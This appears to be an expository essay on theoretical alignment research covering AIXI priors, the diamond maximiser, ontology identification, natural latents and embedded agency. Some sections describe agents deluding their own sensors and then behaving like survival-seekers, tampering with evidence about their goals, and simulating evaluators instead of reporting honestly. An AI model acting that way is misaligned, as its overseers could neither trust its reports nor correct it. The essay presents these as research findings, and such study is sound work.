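Counting every function equally is a strong assumption about the world, because nearly all functions are patternless. Fewer than one bit string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. The no-free-lunch theorem therefore does not show that all methods are equally good in a world with regularities. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the theorem's practical relevance depends on how well a learner's preferences match the problems it meets.

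The universal prior does favor some search methods over others, but Everitt and colleagues found that, under weak assumptions, no computable method finds a maximum much faster than random search on average. A world that is simple to describe can still be hard to search. For example, "a field with one buried coin" is a short description, but it does not help anyone find the coin.

The theorem does rule out learning with no preferences at all. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of a rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. A learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to guess where 0 goes. Most people would say 0. But taking the remainder when x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 is divided by 19 fits the same three examples and sends 0 to 9. There are 19¹⁶ rules that fit, and each possible answer for 0 is given by an equal number of them.

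Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience with earlier problems can't by itself show which rules are likely, because choosing a prior from experience is another learning problem and the same counting applies to it. They imagine a population of creatures in which every possible rule is equally common. Each day the creatures are tested on one number, and only those with the right answer survive. After three days, all the survivors have been right three times, but on the fourth day only one in 19 survives, as chance would predict. Evolution can do better than chance only if the first population already favours some rules, as it might if chemistry produced simple mechanisms more readily than complicated ones.

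A designer can therefore leave out the physics but still needs a prior. Using the universal prior only partly specifies it, because the designer must also choose the universal Turing machine U.

### A prior that experience never corrects

The choice of U matters little for prediction in the long run. Any universal machine can run any other's programs through a translator of fixed length, so changing U changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant when the sequence is computable and deterministic. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no comparable guarantee.

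"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" shows how to build a *dogmatic prior* around any computable policy, for example "take the road every morning". The construction uses what one could call the hell hypothesis. This hypothesis makes the same predictions as an ordinary universal prior as long as the agent follows the policy, but predicts a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. The dogmatic prior gives most of its weight to the hell hypothesis and a little to the ordinary prior. It is still a legitimate universal prior for some choice of U, because every computable world keeps a positive weight.

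Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the hell hypothesis starts with 100 times the weight of the ordinary prior. The road has a value of 0.6 under both. The bridge has a value of 0 with a probability of about 0.99 and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is below 0.01. AIXI therefore takes the road, even if the bridge would really bring the highest possible reward forever.

Both hypotheses gave the same probability to whatever happened on the road, so Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same factor, and the odds are still 100 to 1 after ten thousand mornings. AIXI could test the hell hypothesis only by departing from the policy, which it never does unless it expects almost no reward from the road. In the two towns, AIXI explored because it would lose one day's reward if the result was bad. Here it believes it would lose all future reward, so a longer life does not make exploring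 more attractive.

AIXI can perform very badly as a result. If it earns a reward for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can keep it on a policy that gets only every third bit right, while random guessing would get half right. In a second construction, the *indifference prior*, a coin toss before each step in effect determines whether U swaps AIXI's two actions. If AIXI has a finite lifetime and the coin tosses continue throughout it, both actions always look equally good, so every policy is optimal.

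Leike and Hutter call these contrived machines unnatural, but it is hard to say exactly what makes a machine natural. One proposal requires that U and some reference machine can each run the other's programs with a short translator. But in the example with odds of 100 to 1, the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to run the reference machine's programs, and the proposal doesn't specify which reference machine to use. Markus Müller tried to pick out natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, but this also failed, because the probabilities he was looking for do not exist.

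Ebtekar and colleagues propose giving the machine access to all the information its designer already has, which they call an *information vantage point*. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better only if its code contains extra information about the data. This is a sensible way to choose a language for prediction, but it does not prevent dogmatism, because the courier on the road already predicts its own mornings perfectly well and its mistake is about a bridge it never crosses.

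Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends, as the agent BayesExp does. BayesExp's average performance approaches the best achievable for any choice of U, but Leike and Hutter warn that it must take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. The standard of success is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares the agent with the best it could do from its current situation. A robot that has fallen down the stairs and can no longer move meets this standard perfectly, since no action available to it would do better. Optimistic exploration can also overcome a dogmatic prior, but it carries the same risk of irreversible damage.

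### Utility functions over histories

AIXI as Hutter defined it can pursue only a reward signal. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace the sum of rewards with a utility function over whole histories of actions and observations. One motive is safety. They cite an argument that a reward-maximising agent would seek power even at its creators' expense, and they think letting people specify the agent's goal directly may be useful.

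Some utility functions give the agent no best policy. Suppose the courier can claim a prize once, and the prize is worth 1 − 1/t if claimed on day t. The courier should claim it eventually, but waiting one more day is always better. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be *continuous*, which roughly means that events in the far future make very little difference to utility.

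In the new set-up, the designer also has to decide what it means when the probabilities of the next observation add up to less than 1. This can happen because some programs print observations for a while and then stop, and the halting problem means no algorithm can remove them all from the list. For example, a hypothesis might give each of the two possible observations a probability of 0.25, leaving 0.5 unassigned.

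One interpretation is that the agent might die. Wyeth and Hutter illustrate it with an environment in which a cautious action always gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives 2 but has a ½ chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is weighted by 1/2ᵗ. Always choosing the cautious action gives a total of ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. An agent that always chooses the risky action survives to receive the reward at step t with probability 1/2ᵗ, so its expected total is 2 × (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = ⅔, which is worse than the cautious policy's.

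The other interpretation is that the hypothesis has stopped making predictions, and the agent does not know what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter examine a pessimistic rule for this case, under which the agent assumes the worst continuation. The only possible rewards in this environment are 1 and 2, so even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. This makes the risky policy worth at least 1, and it receives an extra reward of 1 at each step that the hypothesis still predicts. These extra rewards add ¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = ⅓, so the total is 4/3 and the risky policy is better.

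The two interpretations agree if rewards are never negative and a reward of 0 is always possible, because the worst continuation then gives a total reward of 0, the same as death. If all rewards are negative, an agent that treats the missing probability as a chance of death may prefer to die. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches any real chance of death, but they also admit that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. The designer has to choose between the interpretations, because neither the utility function over endless histories nor the universal prior determines the choice.

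### When expected utility has no value

Suppose the nth possible world has probability 1/2ⁿ and utility 2ⁿ. Each world then adds 1 to the expected utility, and the total grows without limit. If every second world has utility −2ⁿ instead, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 without converging.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves that, under a prior like AIXI's, every policy has infinite or undefined expected utility if the utility function is a computable function of perceptions with no upper limit. The prior gives longer programs less weight, but the weights shrink no faster than some computable rate, and the largest numbers that short programs can produce repeatedly outgrow every such rate. Infinitely many possible worlds therefore each add at least 1 to the expected utility. If utility has no lower limit either, expected utility is always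 undefined. The agent cannot compare its options, and more experience does not help, because infinitely many of these worlds still fit whatever it has seen.

De Blanc suggests that the simplest solution is to bound the utility function. Wyeth and Hutter's agents already meet this condition, because a continuous utility function is always bounded when the sets of possible actions and observations are finite. A designer could also have the agent consider fewer worlds, but that would mean supplying some physics after all. A third option is a utility function that depends on more than the agent's perceptions, just as people care about their families and not only about what they see of them. De Blanc notes that the expected utility might still be infinite or undefined in this case.

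## The diamond maximiser: an objective about physical things

AIXI can pursue a reward, or another function of its own actions and observations, without being told what the world contains. But many objectives concern the world itself. In the *diamond maximiser* thought experiment, an agent with unlimited computing power must turn as much matter as possible into diamond. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article from a reference site on AI alignment, measures diamond by counting the carbon atoms that have covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. The thought experiment uses diamond because its definition seems exact. If a designer still can't give the agent this objective, the difficulty can't be the vagueness of a word like "happiness".

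The definition has a small flaw even in ordinary chemistry, because one carbon atom in each molecule of neopentane, a gas, is bonded to four others and so counts as diamond. An agent that maximised the count would still make diamond, since nearly every atom in a lump of diamond counts, compared with only one in five of neopentane's carbon atoms. Making the count refer to real atoms in the first place is much harder, because the physical world, unlike Minecraft, has no inventory to consult.

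### Why pictures of diamonds are not enough

A designer could give an agent like AIXI a camera and score each image by how much diamond it shows. The agent would then score higher by putting a picture of diamonds in front of the camera than by making diamonds.

Ring and Orseau (2011) studied this problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* using a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent alter its observations before they reach it. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a function d. If the world sends the observation o, the agent receives d(o).

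Suppose an agent maximises a reward between 0 and 1. Let P be the probability it gives to the existence of the box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects from real work if the box exists. Using the box earns at least P per step, because the agent can set its reward to 1. Real work earns at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, even if it would bring the highest possible reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

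P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

The threshold is 0.71 if real work earns 0.6, and 0.91 if it earns 0.9. The agent can test the box and become almost certain that it exists, so even a very successful diamond maker would eventually use it.

An agent whose goal is to see a particular image may use the box much sooner. In Ring and Orseau's version, the value of reaching the goal halves with every step it takes. Suppose the box would produce the image in one step with probability P, and the agent could produce it without the box in ten steps. Using the box is worth P/2 and working without it is worth 1/1,024, so the agent uses the box if P is above 1/512.

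Ring and Orseau also considered an agent that seeks observations it can't predict. This agent doesn't use the box all the time, because the real world can surprise it more than its own program can, but its objective isn't to make diamonds either. Ring and Orseau describe their results as arguments, not rigorous proofs.

An agent that deludes itself may still be harmful. Once it has its maximum reward, it can lose that reward only if something changes its code or stops it. Ring and Orseau argue that a reward maximiser with a delusion box can then behave exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

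A diamond maximiser has to treat its camera images as evidence about diamonds, not as the thing to maximise. Its utility function must refer to diamonds in its world model.

### From atoms to nuclei

An *ontology* is the set of kinds of things and properties that a model uses to describe the world. *Ontology identification* is the problem of making an objective refer to the right things in a world model whose ontology may change. This is difficult for AIXI because no general rule exists for reading the number of diamonds from an arbitrary program, even though a program that predicts the camera's images perfectly may well represent every nearby carbon atom.

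The designer could instead fix the terms in advance. Arbital imagines programmers who know the chemistry of 1900 but have never heard of nuclei. They build a version of AIXI, called AIXI-atomic, that considers only universes made of simple atoms. Each atom in a simulated universe has a type number, 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function is then easy to write:

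U = the number of type-6 atoms whose list contains exactly four type-6 atoms

This works in every universe that AIXI-atomic can consider, but the real universe is not one of them. When the agent observes nuclear reactions, it has to explain them using only simple atoms. The simplest such explanation may be a gigantic computer, built from simple atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. AIXI-atomic would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the simulation, though according to Arbital it isn't obvious what the agent would do.

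Letting the agent consider nuclear physics doesn't solve the problem if the utility function stays the same. The function searches a nuclear universe for type-6 atoms, finds none and returns 0. Suppose the agent is almost certain of nuclear physics but gives the giant computer one chance in a million:

| Hypothesis | Probability | Utility of building a diamond factory | Utility of trying to influence the outer universe |
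|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear physics is real | 0.999999 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple atoms simulate it | 0.000001 | 0 | 10 |
| Expected utility | | 0 | 0.00001 |

The agent is almost certain that no outer universe exists, and its beliefs are accurate. It still prefers the second plan because its utility function gives no weight to anything it believes is probable.

A chemist who learned about nuclei would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and that a bond is a pair of shared electrons. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding* and offers no general formula for it. The old utility function also leaves one choice in this step unsettled. A nucleus with six protons can have six, seven or eight neutrons, making it carbon-12, carbon-13 or carbon-14. Carbon-14 is radioactive, and half of it turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. Whether a diamond made from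 it should count in full depends on what the designer wanted diamonds for.

The technical tutorial *Ontology identification* compares this problem with the question of whether chimpanzees are persons. Someone who has met only people and rocks can easily apply the word "person". Once they learn that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have some of those parts, they have to decide what they valued about persons.

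Modern programmers know about nuclei, but they can't be sure that today's physics is final. The problem may also arise long before the agent discovers new physics, because an agent can change how it represents carbon just to save computation.

### When the agent learns its own terms

If the agent learns its own model, it can describe the world in whatever terms predict best, but the designer no longer knows which parts of the model represent carbon. In the tutorial's example, a programmer shows the camera graphite, buckytubes (tiny tubes of carbon) and a diamond, and notes which parts of the model respond. This method resembles using linear probes to find planned moves in the Sokoban network. The agent then revises its model to make it more efficient, and the programmer has to start again.

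A probe also can't find a distinction that the model doesn't represent. A model trained like MuZero's might not distinguish diamond from glass if the difference never affected anything it had to predict.

### Translating utilities between two models

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposes a way to carry a utility function over from an old model to a new one. De Blanc says an agent faces an *ontological crisis* when its objective is undefined in its new model. The agent can't plan until it has translated the objective.

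His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. Each model gives the probabilities of the next state for every action, and the probabilities of the agent's sensor readings in every state. The method looks for a table φ that gives, for each new state s, the probability φ(t|s) that it corresponds to each old state t. The new utility is the average of the old ones:

new utility of s = Σ over t of φ(t|s) × old utility of t

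To find φ, a program also looks for a second table that translates in the opposite direction. It adjusts both tables so that the two models' predictions match as closely as possible after translation. For example, it translates a state of the new model into the old one, predicts the result of an action there, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's prediction. It does the same for the sensor readings. The program minimises the sum of the mismatches, which De Blanc measures by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

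He tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best translation matched the new ends with the old ends and split the new middle square almost equally between the two old middle squares. The last column of the table shows what the same translation would give if the old squares had been worth 0, 10, 20 and 30.

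| New square | Corresponding old square | Utility, if only the right end counts | Utility, if the old squares were worth 0, 10, 20 and 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 15 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 30 |

These are sensible answers, and the method reached them without any labels on the squares. But de Blanc calls it ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. If each model described the world with twenty yes-or-no features, φ would have about a trillion entries. Even in the corridor, the program often stopped at a translation it couldn't improve by small changes, so he took the best of ten runs.

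The method also matches states only by how they behave. It would probably translate carbon-13 as carbon, because their chemistry is almost the same. For carbon-14 it might give a probability that depended on how much radioactive decay disrupted the match. That probability would have little to do with whether the designer wants radioactive diamonds.

### Utility functions that look things up in a learned model

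Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that the designer describe the valuable things and let the agent find them in whatever model it learns. The agent first infers the most probable model q from its history h of actions and observations. It then computes utility from the model's hidden states:

u(h) = Σ over z of P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Here z is one possible history of the hidden states, and u_q is the utility function after the agent has matched the designer's description to something in q. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.8 to a sealed box containing ten grams of diamond and 0.2 to the box being empty. If utility is measured in grams of diamond, the box has an expected utility of 8. A photograph of a kilogram of diamonds adds no utility, provided the model correctly treats it as a photograph.

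Hibbard uses a small example to show why such an agent would not use a delusion box. The world consists of three hidden bits, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is 1 if the previous r and v differed and 0 if they were the same, except that 1% of the time the result is flipped. The agent normally observes s and v, but the delusion box lets it replace both readings with any values it chooses. It scores 1 whenever its guess matches "the variable that is not observed", which in this world is r.

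Without the box, the agent always guesses correctly, because r is whatever s was one step earlier. With the box, it has to work out r from its last real observations, and the random errors in s accumulate. Its chance of a correct guess falls to about 0.95 after ten steps and 0.66 after a hundred. The score depends on r, so false readings can't raise it, and the agent keeps watching the world.

Hibbard points out that this protection would fail in a world with no randomness, because an agent with an accurate model could predict r forever without looking and would lose nothing by using the box. He supports the approach with two examples rather than a general proof.

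A model-based utility function also requires an accurate model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. He regards this mistake as a much simpler failure than self-delusion.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) agrees that an agent with a fixed utility function over the inner state of the world has no direct incentive to delude itself. But it concludes that such functions do not guarantee safety, because an agent that is still learning which utility function it should have can tamper with the evidence to favour one that is easier to satisfy. For example, an agent unsure whether its designers want diamond or graphite could arrange to receive messages that ask for graphite.

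The designer's description of diamond is the other weak point, since it may match nothing in the learned model, or several things. "Atoms bonded to four atoms of the same kind" fits diamond, but it also fits crystalline silicon. Adding "with six protons" would exclude silicon, but only if the model includes protons. Arbital suggests repeating the search for diamond after every revision of the model. To make the search possible, the designer would restrict the agent to models written in a language that names objects and their causes. The search could still miss the carbon if the objects in the model formed a computer and the carbon appeared only in that computer's simulation.

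Hibbard's proposal also indicates how much physics a designer must supply. If the designer knows the environment completely, as in chess, they can write the utility function in the model's own terms. If they know part of it, as with the physical world, they can write descriptions. If they know nothing about it, a model-based utility function is impossible. Hibbard adds that using a reward signal does not remove the need for this knowledge, because a signal that guides the agent accurately already contains a great deal of it.

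### Learning what a diamond is from examples

People learn the word "diamond" from examples, and an agent might do the same. Suppose the designers show an agent thousands of stones, ask whether each is a diamond, and reward correct answers. Training might produce an agent that reports what it believes about the stone, or one that predicts the result of the designers' test. If the test classified every training stone correctly, both agents would give the same answers and earn the same rewards. They would differ only when they met a fake that passes the test. As a maximiser, the second agent would make whatever passes the test and takes the fewest resources to produce.

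*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that no training method that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an agent that reports its beliefs honestly, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The method may instead produce an agent that simulates the evaluators. The difficulty arises because feedback can't depend on *latent* variables, which the evaluators can't observe directly.

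The theorem rules out certainty, but it doesn't show that the bad result is likely. It also doesn't exclude methods that examine an agent's internal workings or favour honest agents for some other reason, such as simplicity.

Arbital considers teaching the agent that diamonds are whatever causes the labelled pictures. But the lamp, the camera and the person who chose the label also cause each picture, along with the diamond. When several causes fit, Arbital recommends that the agent ask its programmers which one they meant instead of pursuing a mixture of the causes. The agent then has to find the programmers in its model, and if it has learned to recognise them as arrangements of simple atoms, the original problem returns.

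In the comments on Arbital's article, a critic objects that the problem comes from the choice of example. Diamond is so easy to define, the critic argues, that people are tempted to write the definition into a fixed model, which nobody would try with a more realistic goal. If an agent can learn from experience what "programmer" refers to, it should be able to learn in the same way what the word refers to after its model of physics changes. This is a strong objection to the story of AIXI-atomic, and it makes the step from atoms to nuclei look much less dangerous for an agent that learns its concepts. But learning doesn't remove the ambiguity in the examples the agent learns from, and the critic grants that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a problem.

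### The pointers problem

The discussion so far has assumed that the designer knows what diamonds are. Wentworth describes a wider difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, which are hidden variables in their models of the world. They want these things to be a certain way in reality, not just to appear so. But the variables are defined only within those models, and some may not correspond to anything real. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. If there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what an AI should do to help.

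An AI can therefore use the person's model, but then its predictions may be badly wrong. Or it can use its own, better model, in which the things the person values may not be defined. An agent in an ontological crisis faces a similar problem, but it can examine both its old model and its new one, whereas the AI usually has no direct access to the person's model.

Asking the person doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. Some of the worlds include a genocide in a distant country, but most of the pictures don't show it. The person ranks a world low only if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, so the AI may conclude that the person objects only to killings that reach the news. If the AI instead asks for a ranking of its possible actions, the person has to predict their results. The person can hardly do that when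 the results don't fit their model of the world at all, as would happen if a medieval farmer were asked to rank plans for genetic engineering.

Watching what people do reveals even less, because someone may care about the happiness of strangers whom their choices will never affect, and their behaviour would not show it.

### Concepts that two models must share

Wentworth thinks some concepts are better than "ghost". Trees, for example, form a pattern that repeats across the Earth, and even an alien could notice that examining one tree helps predict another. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) turned this idea into a theorem about when one agent's hidden variable must be a function of another's.

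Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. The theorem uses two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once the hidden variable is known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂. The variable explains everything the two have in common.
- *Redundancy*: the value of the hidden variable can be worked out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

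If Bob's variable satisfies mediation and Alice's satisfies redundancy, then Bob's variable determines Alice's. For example, let X₁ and X₂ be two chips from the same stone. Alice can tell from either chip whether the stone is diamond, so this is something the chips have in common. Bob's variable explains everything the chips have in common, so it must determine whether the stone is diamond, even if Bob has no word for diamond and describes the stone in terms of quantum fields.

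A variable that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas is a standard example, because a thermometer gives the same reading in any part of the container, and the detailed motions in distant parts are otherwise almost unrelated. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, conversely, if Alice's variable satisfies mediation and is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, then Alice's variable is a natural latent. Since Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, Alice's variable must be a function of each of them alone.

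Real concepts satisfy the conditions only approximately, but the theorem allows for this. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias and two batches of 1,000 flips. The same side nearly always comes up more often in both batches. Someone who has seen one batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem guarantees that any variable that fully explains the link between the batches, such as the coin's bias, determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

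This is promising for the diamond maximiser. The two agents have to agree only about the chips, so the result can still hold after the discovery of nuclei if the old and new physics make the same predictions about ordinary stones. Ghosts may be different because a believer and a sceptic can disagree about what they will observe in a haunted house, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

The theorem shows that a translation exists but not how to find it. Wentworth and Lorell leave open how to discover which words refer to which natural latents. They also note that many pairs of observations have no natural latent. The theorem also requires the agents to divide what they observe into the same two parts, which they may not do if their senses are very different.

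Diamond is probably one of the easiest cases for the theory, which has had little testing on the concepts that matter most to people. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticises the work for returning repeatedly to gases, dogs and trees while very rarely considering friendship, loyalty or goodness. It proposes a broader list of examples that includes monogamy and consciousness. In the discussion below it, one reader suspects that even "chair" may fail, because stools and airplane seats share a use, sitting, rather than a physical pattern. The essay's author hopes that some concepts are so useful that almost every agent will acquire them, but calls this an untested empirical claim.

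### An agent made of the matter it models

In Arbital's thought experiment, the diamond maximiser runs on a computer that nothing in the universe can damage or alter. A real diamond maximiser would be part of the physical world it models. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems this creates, contrasts a person playing a video game with a person living in the world. The player is outside the game and can in principle hold all of it in mind.

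An agent inside its world is smaller than the world, so it can't store an exact model of it, and the true world is usually missing from the possibilities it considers. In that case, according to the survey, the agent may still predict its observations well, but its probabilities may oscillate forever and its estimates of hidden variables may be bad. This is a serious problem for a diamond maximiser, because the amount of diamond in the world is a hidden variable.

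The agent also has to model itself, and its model can affect what it describes. The survey gives the example of someone mapping an unfinished road while the builders read each map and build something different from what it shows, so no map can be right. Similarly, a diamond maximiser that publishes its forecast of next year's diamond production may change how much diamond people produce.

A small agent has to describe most of the world in high-level terms, such as tables and chairs, and use atoms only where it needs them. The survey points out an advantage of this, which is that people kept their values when physicists replaced atoms with quantum fields, because those values concern things at the higher level. A diamond maximiser might also keep its objective through such a change if the objective referred to diamonds as jewellers know them. But the survey has no answer for what should happen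 to values when the higher level itself changes radically, and it treats moving between levels of description as an open problem.
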